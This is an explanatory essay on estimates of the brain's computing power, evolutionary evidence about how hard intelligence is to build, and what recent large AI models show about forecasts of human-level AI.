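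The size of even the smallest possible imitation might not measure how much useful computation the neuron does. Predicting exactly how a pebble will bounce down a hillside takes a great deal of arithmetic, but the pebble does no useful computation. The network had to reproduce a cell's response to random input to within one millisecond, but synapses in a living brain often fail to pass on a signal, so the brain can hardly depend on every spike being exactly right. ELSC leaves the question of which of these abilities the brain uses to future work.

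The result also adds little to what researchers would have to discover. In the researchers' interpretation, learning changes only the first layer of the imitating network, where the synapses are, and the deeper layers stay fixed. If those deeper layers are much the same in every cell of a given type, they are a small design that the brain uses billions of times, and reproducing that complexity is mainly a problem for hardware.

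### Dettmers's estimate

How big a problem it might be was the subject of a long blog post from 2015 by Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher. Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's figures for the brain rested on outdated neuroscience, because they counted only signals crossing synapses and ignored the work of dendrites. He compared a single neuron to a whole convolutional network, a type of artificial network that applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. His total comes from multiplying these numbers:

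8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s

The first two are the number of neurons and how often each fires per second. These are followed by 10,000 synapses per neuron and 50 dendrites with five branches each, both over five time steps. Dettmers chose five steps because people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is about 2 to 6 frames of video.

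Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound because it left out protein signalling, gene regulation and the brain's non-neuronal cells, among other things. The fastest computer at the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached 0.58×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work, about 21 doublings short of the estimate. He calculated that computers would close the gap by 2037 on an optimistic trend, by 2053 on the trend of the previous 60 years, or by 2078 if each doubling took three years. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

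All three of those dates fall before 2100. Dettmers reached a later date by assuming that the brain needs much more computation than his lower bound and that neural networks would use supercomputers even less efficiently than the practical test did. The second assumption was wrong. Tianhe-2 ran that test at under 2 percent of its speed on the standard benchmark, whereas large language models typically train at 30 to 50 percent of their chips' peak speed.

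Steven Byrnes challenged the 10²¹ figure itself in 2021. He objected to multiplying synapses by branches, because most synapses are not on any given branch. A program could work out what happens at each synapse, add up the effects within each branch, and then combine the branches. That takes something like 10,000 + 250 steps instead of Dettmers's 10,000 × 250, which cuts the total about 240-fold. Byrnes also saw no need to compare five past moments at the synapse with five in the branch, a factor of 25, when a program can keep a running record of the neuron's state, as in the equation for V above. Most synapses are also silent at any moment, which removes roughly another factor of ten. Together these changes lower the total about 50,000-fold, to 2×10¹⁶. Byrnes offered that number to show that 10²¹ was not a minimum, not as his own estimate. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident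 of this criticism than ever.

Dettmers's estimate also assigns almost all of the computation to the cerebellum. Since some people live fairly ordinary lives without one, most of the 10²¹ can't be necessary for human intelligence.

Dettmers called it arrogant to think that engineers could do with less computation than the brain uses. He pointed out that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have made them very efficient. That is a fair argument against assuming that engineers could use much less. But brains are made of living cells, which also have to grow, feed and repair themselves, and evolution could never start again with different materials. The most efficient brain possible under those conditions may still be much less efficient than the most efficient machine.

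### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He looked for an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum needed. He compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to study, since counting its bricks can show how many are enough but not the fewest that would work.

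Carlsmith gave most weight to counting what neurons do. A companion article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith separately allowed each of 10¹¹ neurons 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to determine when to fire, an allowance that covers some computation in the dendrites. The total is the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His firing rates are 200 to 2,000 times lower than the one Dettmers used, which explains much of their disagreement.

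He expected slower processes such as chemical signalling to add little computation, even where they matter to what the brain does. A rough calculation supports this. If gene regulation took a million operations per neuron once a minute, the whole brain would need 10¹⁷ operations a minute, or 1.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is well within the range.

Three other methods gave him a check:

- **Scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate.** Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the retina does the work of 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer networks that predict the retina's output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but they may use far more computation than the task requires.
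- **Energy.** Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing a bit of information, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts would pay for at most about 7×10²¹ erasures a second.
- **Communication.** AI Impacts estimated how fast signals travel around the brain, compared this with computers, and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet this figure.

The energy limit makes Dettmers's number hard to believe as a lower bound on the brain's computation. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, a brain doing 10²¹ FLOP per second would be within a factor of seven of the limit. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the limit requires. The comparison isn't conclusive, because imitating a physical process can take many operations even if the process erases almost nothing.

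Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He acknowledged that the total could be about 10²¹ if every neuron needed a network like that of Beniaguev and colleagues. Two methods give this figure, but both probably overcount, one by modeling each cell in needless detail and the other by multiplying where it should add.

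### What Dettmers argues now

Dettmers later became known for methods that let large networks run on less hardware, and in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) he describes training AI agents that write software. He is still sceptical about human-level AI, but for different reasons. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues that computation is physical and that hardware is running out of ways to improve. It does not rely on the 10²¹ estimate.

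In the essay, Dettmers argues that moving data around a chip is now the main difficulty, because arithmetic has improved much more than memory. He thinks that graphics chips, which do most of the computation in AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added one-time improvements, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each further step in a model's ability takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to provide them, but now companies have to spend more to get them, and he saw "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

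The point about one-off improvements is a good one, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more before reaching 1. It is less clear why better methods should run out at the same time. Dettmers's argument that the transformer is close to physically optimal is about how efficiently it moves and combines information on a chip, and doesn't show that it learns as much as possible from its data. A year after the essay, models were still improving quickly. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, so his doubts about robots don't count against AI that does only intellectual work.

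### What a factor of a million does to the date

If the brain's work takes 10²¹ FLOP/s and not 10¹⁵, the machine has to be a million times more powerful. When computation grows by a factor g each year, the delay in years is

log(1,000,000) / log(g)

Effective computation includes gains from better methods as well as from more hardware. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the delay is about 11 years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7, the delay is about 6 years.

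| Growth in computation | Delay from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10.7 times a year | 6 years |
| 3.6 times a year | 11 years |
| Doubling every year, as Kurzweil assumed | 20 years |
| Doubling every 1.8 years, Dettmers's long-run trend | 36 years |
| Doubling every 3 years, Dettmers's slow case | 60 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the computation needed to train a system rises in proportion to the computation needed to run it, and that the date of human-level AI depends on hardware rather than design.

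Forecasts of human-level AI depend more on how fast computing power grows than on how much computation one neuron performs. At the fastest growth rate in the table, underestimating the brain's computation by a factor of a million would delay human-level AI by only several years, while at the slowest rate the delay would be two generations. If growth stopped altogether, a machine that was a million times too weak would remain so. Dettmers's newer argument is therefore a stronger challenge to early forecasts than his estimate of the brain was.

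A high figure would also make human-level AI expensive to use. Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one chip has the raw speed to do a person's work, and renting it costs around two dollars an hour. If the work requires 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would take a million chips and cost around two million dollars an hour. Companies might build such a machine to prove that they could, but it would not replace many workers or speed up research much until the price had fallen enormously.

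## What evolution tells us about the difficulty of building intelligence

The brain looks hard to copy because its neurons have elaborate dendrites, its brainstem has thousands of cell types, and a single cell can use more than one learning rule. People who hold the complex-machinery view often conclude that AI must be hard to build too. This conclusion assumes that evolution would have produced a simpler brain if a simpler one could have done the same job.

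### Why the brain would look intricate either way

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued against this premise in 2021, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on birds and planes. He was writing about transformative AI, not human-level AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a plain network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough.
2. Evolution would still not have built one, because animals can't afford a brain that size or a childhood that long.
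3. It would have squeezed the same abilities into a smaller brain with specialised modules, instincts and economies of every kind.
4. So people would have the intricate brains they have now.
5. The brain's intricacy is therefore almost no evidence about whether the plain network would be enough.

The second step is easy to believe. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so one ten times as large would need twice as much as the whole body uses now, and it would have to fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give an animal far more chances to be eaten before it bred, so being born with an instinct is often better than having to learn the same behavior. Evolution also needs few extra resources to find elaborate designs, because it already tests millions of animals in every generation.

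Kokotajlo adds that evolution wouldn't select for a brain with no inborn drives, however clever, because an animal with such a brain wouldn't try to reproduce. He suspects that most of the brain's complexity serves to direct its abilities toward survival and reproduction. Byrnes's steering subsystem is a detailed version of the same idea.

The argument is really about likelihoods. Call it "easy" if a large plain network is enough and "hard" if it isn't. Then

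odds of easy, after seeing the brain = odds before × P(intricate brain | easy) / P(intricate brain | hard)

If an intricate brain is certain when intelligence is hard to build and 95 percent likely when it is easy, then someone who started at 50 percent for "easy" should drop only to about 49 percent on learning that the brain is intricate. To drop to 10 percent, they would have to think that evolution would produce a plain-looking brain eight times out of nine if intelligence were easy to build. Few people who know how intricate kidneys and immune systems are would expect that.

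This seems right about intricacy in general, but signs of simplicity can still be strong evidence. If simple-looking brains turned up 5 percent of the time when intelligence is easy to build and 0.5 percent of the time when it is hard, finding one would be ten-to-one evidence that it is easy. So the argument doesn't weaken the evidence that sensory areas learn in similar ways, but it does mean that another discovery about dendrites changes very little.

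### Engines before aeroplanes

Kokotajlo's main example is the invention of the aeroplane. People flew in 1903, even though a sceptic in the 1890s could have correctly pointed out that nobody understood how birds steered or how buzzards soared without flapping, and that evolution had needed an enormous number of generations to make birds.

Kokotajlo guessed that the key variable was engine power per kilogram, and found that the Wright brothers' engine was close to bird muscle on that measure. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, which showed that power per kilogram had improved over a long period and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are incomplete, and many of the steam engines look worse than they were because their figures include the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and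 experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but the decade of its invention depended on progress in engines. He suggests that the corresponding variables for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training.

The obvious objection is that engineers also had to understand lift. An aircraft in level flight needs, for every kilogram it weighs,

power = g × v / (η × L/D)

where g is the strength of gravity, v is speed, η is the efficiency of the propeller, and L/D is the lift the craft gets for each unit of drag. Doubling the power available per kilogram makes up for a wing only half as good. So engines really can replace some knowledge of aerodynamics, and this is the sense in which Kokotajlo thinks computation can replace insight. He doesn't claim that a bad design will work if it is made bigger, only that more designs become good enough.

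But stability and control don't appear in the formula. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine in 1903 with roughly four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights', but his machine fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo's example of a crude craft that a strong enough engine would make possible was U-shaped, with rotors at the tips and its weight slung low for balance. He later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady a craft like that.

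Aerodynamics matured over a century, at about the same time as engines did. George Cayley distinguished lift from thrust in 1799, Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s, and the Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901. So we can't tell from a single success whether engines or aerodynamics were the bottleneck. Flight is also one function, and anyone watching can see within seconds whether a machine is flying, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a machine is good at running a company.

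Other cases give mixed evidence. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, using an enzyme that chemists still can't match, yet industry has made ammonia from nitrogen since 1913 using high heat and pressure. But bacteria also build copies of themselves from simple chemicals, and no machine does anything similar. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a proper survey of such cases.

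The more useful part of the essay is its standard for objections. Anyone who says that AI is far off because brains have some property X has to show both that AI needs X and that researchers won't get X soon after they have enough size and training. Kokotajlo's test case is data efficiency. Managing a company or designing a chip gives a learner few examples, so AI that needs many examples may never be good at such tasks, and decades of research had not made networks learn from as few examples as people do. He thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. Somebody in 1895 could have said much the same about fuel economy and control in the air, but aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's fuel economy, and the problem of control didn't delay them for long.

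Most of the brain's known complications fail this standard so far, because nobody has shown that AI needs them. They therefore don't support a late forecast for human-level AI, though that isn't a reason to forecast an early one.

### The short distance from apes to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, a small fraction of the time that animals have had brains. Chimpanzees don't do mathematics or write software. If so little evolution produced such a large difference in ability, the design that ape brains lack can't be very big, and a machine that reached the level of an ape might be close to the level of a person.

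The genetic difference puts a limit on the size of that design, though a loose one. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) covers the repetitive regions that earlier comparisons left out. Salvo's *The “1 Percent” Deception*, an article in a Christian magazine that objects to the familiar figure of 1 percent, takes from the new data that 1.5 to 1.6 percent of letters differ where the human and chimpanzee genomes can be lined up. With d = 0.015, recording which letters changed and what they changed to takes

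−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d) + d log₂ 3 ≈ 0.136 bits per letter

or about 53 megabytes over the whole genome. Roughly half of the changes happened on the chimpanzee side, which leaves 26.

Salvo also reports that 12.5 to 13.3 percent of the genomes can't be lined up. Written out letter by letter, that is another 100 megabytes. This brings the strict upper bound on all the differences to about 150 megabytes, six times what Kurzweil allowed for the design of the entire brain, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The real number must be far smaller. When a long stretch of DNA has been copied to a new place, every letter of the copy counts as a difference, but an instruction to copy the stretch would take only a few dozen bits. Most single-letter changes also have no effect. If a tenth of the 26 megabytes matters, the human additions come to under 3 megabytes, and much of that concerns skin,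 guts and immunity. That is small compared with the rest of the genome, but 3 megabytes would still hold about a hundred programs the length of nanoGPT.

The effects of those changes on the brain are better evidence than their size in bits. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the loose cell nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) describes the results for more than 30 species. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are bigger too, while among primates it is only 10 or 11 times as large. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, but brains of the same weight in different orders of mammals can contain very different numbers of neurons.

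Herculano-Houzel found 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as the primate rule predicts for a brain of that size. She therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. A later study she directed found that the prefrontal cortex holds the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* says our ancestors possibly got past an energy limit that still holds other apes back.

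A brain can triple in size without much new design. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to growth that continues at the foetal rate into early infancy, which evolution achieved by changing how a few regulatory genes are expressed. This is close to what the simple-network view would predict, since a threefold increase is far smaller than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

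The widely cited count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, a sample that only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. The same method applied to five women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This makes it doubtful that humans fall exactly on the primate line. But even 61 billion is about twice a gorilla's number, and whether the increase was a doubling or a tripling hardly matters for forecasts.

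A more serious challenge is that brain size may not explain the difference. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as growth. One proposed example was a large spindle-shaped neuron that seemed to occur only in apes and humans and was much more common in humans, but researchers have since found it in whales and elephants. Neuron counts can't settle the question, because two brains with the same numbers of cells could be wired differently.

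Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from what people learn from one another rather than from the brain itself. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they had no writing, algebra or science. People today are far more capable mostly because they can learn what others have already worked out. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but were correct roughly twice as often on tasks that involved learning from others or communicating.

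This reply weakens the argument because it implies that tripling an ape's brain might not, by itself, produce anything as impressive as a physicist, so the brain's growth explains less than it seems to. But it also helps the argument, because if language and culture supply most of the rest, engineers don't have to invent that part. People have already written much of it down. Engineers would still have to reproduce whatever allowed humans to accumulate culture when chimpanzees barely do, and that might be a small change or a very improbable one.

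The comparison also leaves out everything humans and chimpanzees share. If nearly all the difficulty is in building ape-level intelligence, the short step from ape to human gives little reason to think human-level intelligence is easy to build.

### Only successful planets have anyone to ask

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have used a broader argument that covers the earlier steps as well. They argue that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two versions of this argument. In the first, engineers would repeat evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom find that this would take far more computation than a century of improvement at the historical rate would provide, unless engineers could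 make the search many orders of magnitude more efficient. In the second, evolution's success shows only that the problem can't be extremely difficult.

Both versions depend on the assumption that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to find. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, brains can improve smoothly from the first nerve nets to human level, and most planets with life produce intelligent life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. Anyone able to wonder about this lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would observe our own existence in either case, just as we would observe an intricate brain whether or not AI was easy. Kokotajlo uses this kind of reasoning against late forecasts, but here it counts against early ones.

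Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers there are. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails.
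- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see the room number. Seeing it cancels the advantage exactly, and you end at even odds.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily. A universe in which most planets with life produce people contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers as one in which almost none do, and no ordinary evidence could outweigh that ratio. Shulman and Bostrom note that this conclusion is suspiciously strong given how little empirical evidence it requires. Under the same assumption, anyone who initially gives any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does.

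With the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, and we have to look at things that observers were not bound to see. One is timing. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of getting through n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and people arrived with roughly 1.1 billion left. Among planets like ours where intelligence evolved, the share where it arrived this early or earlier would be

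(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

The probability is 51 percent for three hard steps, 21 percent for seven and about 1 percent for twenty. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and our ancestors can't have gotten through hundreds of them by luck.

The model also shows that the hard steps on a successful planet should be spread fairly evenly over its history, however much they differ in difficulty. Two of them are therefore very unlikely to fall within the last 6 million years, though one could, since the final hard step might be the one that produced people. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step separates us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. But "hard" has a very demanding meaning here. A step that usually takes blind evolution half a billion years would not count, and the model doesn't estimate how long such a step would take engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say that confidence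 in engineers has to rest on other grounds.

### Crows, octopuses and the same trick twice

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, gives a better test. A planet with observers must have evolved each thing intelligence requires at least once, but not necessarily twice. Suppose one theory gives a lineage an even chance of developing complex cognition from some starting point, and another gives it one chance in a thousand. Our own ancestors' success doesn't distinguish between the two theories. An independent success in another lineage favours the first theory by 500 to 1, if that was the only other lineage that could have succeeded. If many others could have, the ratio is smaller.

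Crows and octopuses are the usual examples of intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Octopuses use tools and open jars, and their last shared ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had hardly any brain.

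For crows, this depends on whether the complicated circuits evolved separately or came from the common ancestor. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them, because a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge is wired much like the mammalian cortex. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the ridge and the cortex grow from different parts of the embryonic brain.

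Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos and compared them with neurons in mice and geckos. In all three animals, one kind of neuron receives sensory signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result out. But birds and mammals make these neurons in a different order and from different parts of the embryo. The excitatory neurons also differed in which genes were active, while the inhibitory ones were very similar. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats.

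*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports a similar split. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but excitatory types have diverged outside the region of the hippocampus. The third study found stretches of DNA that help control the development of these regions in mice, chickens and humans alike.

The dispute isn't over. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) calls the studies the best evidence yet for separate evolution, but reports that experts still disagree about whether they vindicate Puelles or Karten. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) stresses how much the underlying cell populations have in common and describes the conflicting models as unresolved. Most likely, the two lineages inherited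 many of the parts from their common ancestor and assembled them separately.

If so, the step from a lizard-like brain to a crow's or a monkey's was not a freak event. Birds also show that advanced cognition doesn't require a cortex with six neat layers. For much of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists thought it did, and they took bird behaviour to be mostly reflex because birds lack such a cortex. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, compares the abilities of birds with 10-gram brains to those of chimpanzees with 400-gram brains. This is possible partly because birds' neurons are packed very tightly. A macaw has slightly more neurons in the part of its brain that corresponds to the cortex than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex.

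Some features have evolved more than once, which might mean that they are needed. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately: many neurons for combining information, a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to such areas, and a way of holding items in working memory. This short list fits a design with a modest number of important ideas better than one with hundreds.

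Shulman and Bostrom see limits to the evidence from convergent evolution. A crow's brain might use methods that, like a chess program's, can't be extended to human-level intelligence. No other species has reached human level independently, although people may have prevented that by taking over the planet first. The common ancestors could also have had some lucky feature that later made intelligence possible in several lineages. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the ancestor already had.

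On the simple-network view, the learning rule is the most important thing that evolution might have found by luck. Birds and mammals may have inherited theirs from the same ancestor. If so, their separate success shows that a good learning rule can support several architectures, but not that such a rule is easy to find. In 2003, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that synapses in the octopus's memory centre strengthen with use much as ours do, but without the NMDA receptors that this usually requires in mammals. This suggests that evolution arrived at similar learning by more than one route, though both routes began with neurons and synapses inherited from a shared ancestor. AI researchers already have working substitutes for neurons, synapses and the learning rule, so they start well past the point where the evolutionary record is least informative.

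## What large artificial networks show

AI researchers have had simple artificial neurons since the 1950s, but computers became fast enough to train very large networks of them only around 2012. The performance of these networks since then has been a test of both views of the brain. On the simple-network view, one kind of network should keep improving at many different tasks as it grows. On the complex-machinery view, a general network should do well at narrow tasks and then stall, because making it larger would not supply the missing parts.

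### Old forecasts and what came of them

The board game Go was once the standard example of a task that needed human judgement. Chess programs look many moves ahead, but Go has far too many possible moves for that to work well, and strong players say they judge positions partly by feel. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. By 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, thought it would take about ten more years. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had started by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Almost the same program then learned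 chess and the Japanese game shogi.

People who expected a lot from large networks have made bad forecasts too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because networks would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Networks had become very good at finding particular things in scans, but that was only part of a radiologist's job.

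Kurzweil was right to expect a lot from scale but wrong about how AI would advance. He put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. A $700 graphics card released in 2020 performed about 3×10¹³ operations per second at standard precision, roughly 1/300 of his estimate for the brain. Engineers built language models before hardware became that cheap, and without the study of the brain that he thought they would need.

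In 2011, Allen and Greaves observed that children first acquire general knowledge of the world and then refine it, whereas AI researchers had built programs with deep knowledge of narrow areas and failed to combine them into anything general. The diagnosis was good, but they wrongly concluded that solving the problem would require a theory of human cognition. Language models learn in the order that Allen and Greaves attributed to children, first getting general knowledge from a huge amount of text and then receiving specialised training, and researchers achieved this without such a theory.

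Gary Marcus, the psychologist who joined Marblestone in arguing against a uniform cortex, made some of the clearest sceptical predictions. In 2022 he offered to bet $100,000 that by 2029 AI would still fail at three or more of five tasks. These included turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. With three years left, AI has come much closer to converting the proofs than to working as a cook.

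### The position in late 2026

GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph in 2019. A year later its much larger successor, GPT-3, could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Since then, models have reached top scores on most tests within a year or two, which makes progress hard to measure over longer periods.

Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this by fitting many tests to one scale. Its Capabilities Index gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them so that the scores come out as close as possible to

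score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model can then be placed on the scale without taking every test. The best score rose by about 14 points in a year, from about 145 in March 2025 to 159 in March 2026. It rose another 15 in the next eight months, when Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This is good evidence that progress has not stalled, but the scale has no mark for human level and covers only what the tests cover, so it doesn't show how far there is left to go.

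The recent gains came partly from a new training signal, not only from growth in size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a clear acceleration in three of four measures of progress. The group attributes it to reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before they reply.

Large networks also used to be weak at unfamiliar problems, which the ARC-AGI tests try to measure. In the third version, the model plays a series of small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which launched this version, reported that people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted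 for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The March result therefore did not show that general networks lacked a faculty for new problems.

The most striking result so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent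 checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then looking for a setting in which two ideas could be combined. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial.

This was a collaboration, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But no text that Claude learned from contained the proof, so such models can do more than repeat what people have written.

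Language models are further behind at physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Thirty of those successes came from perfect scores on three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, all the models together put only five dishes in the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

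It is still surprising that language models can control robots at all. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave an earlier version of Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five rounds. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the company Playground ranks language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every design made specifically for robots.

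### General methods, and what they borrow from people

Large networks of a few standard kinds, all trained by backpropagation, can now play Go and unfamiliar games, hold conversations, do mathematics and perform some tasks with robot hands. Thirty years ago, each of these would have been a separate research field with its own techniques. So general learning methods exist, and they work on a much wider range of problems than most supporters of the complex-machinery view expected.

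The success of language models is weak evidence about whether the brain is simple or complex, because they learn from text that people wrote with whatever machinery their brains contain. Suppose the brain has a hundred specialised mechanisms for telling causes apart, following what others intend, and so on. Their results would appear throughout the text, and a general network that predicts text well would have to reproduce many of them. The network would therefore perform the same way whether the brain was simple or complex. The same problem arises with the evolved training signals that Byrnes and Marblestone emphasise.

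AlphaGo Zero avoids this objection because it learned nothing from people. But it learned a game with a few rules, and it had unlimited practice and a clear result at the end of every game. Nobody has built a network that begins with random weights, learns from ordinary experience without human writing, and becomes good at many things. Such a network would be a much better test of the simple-network view.

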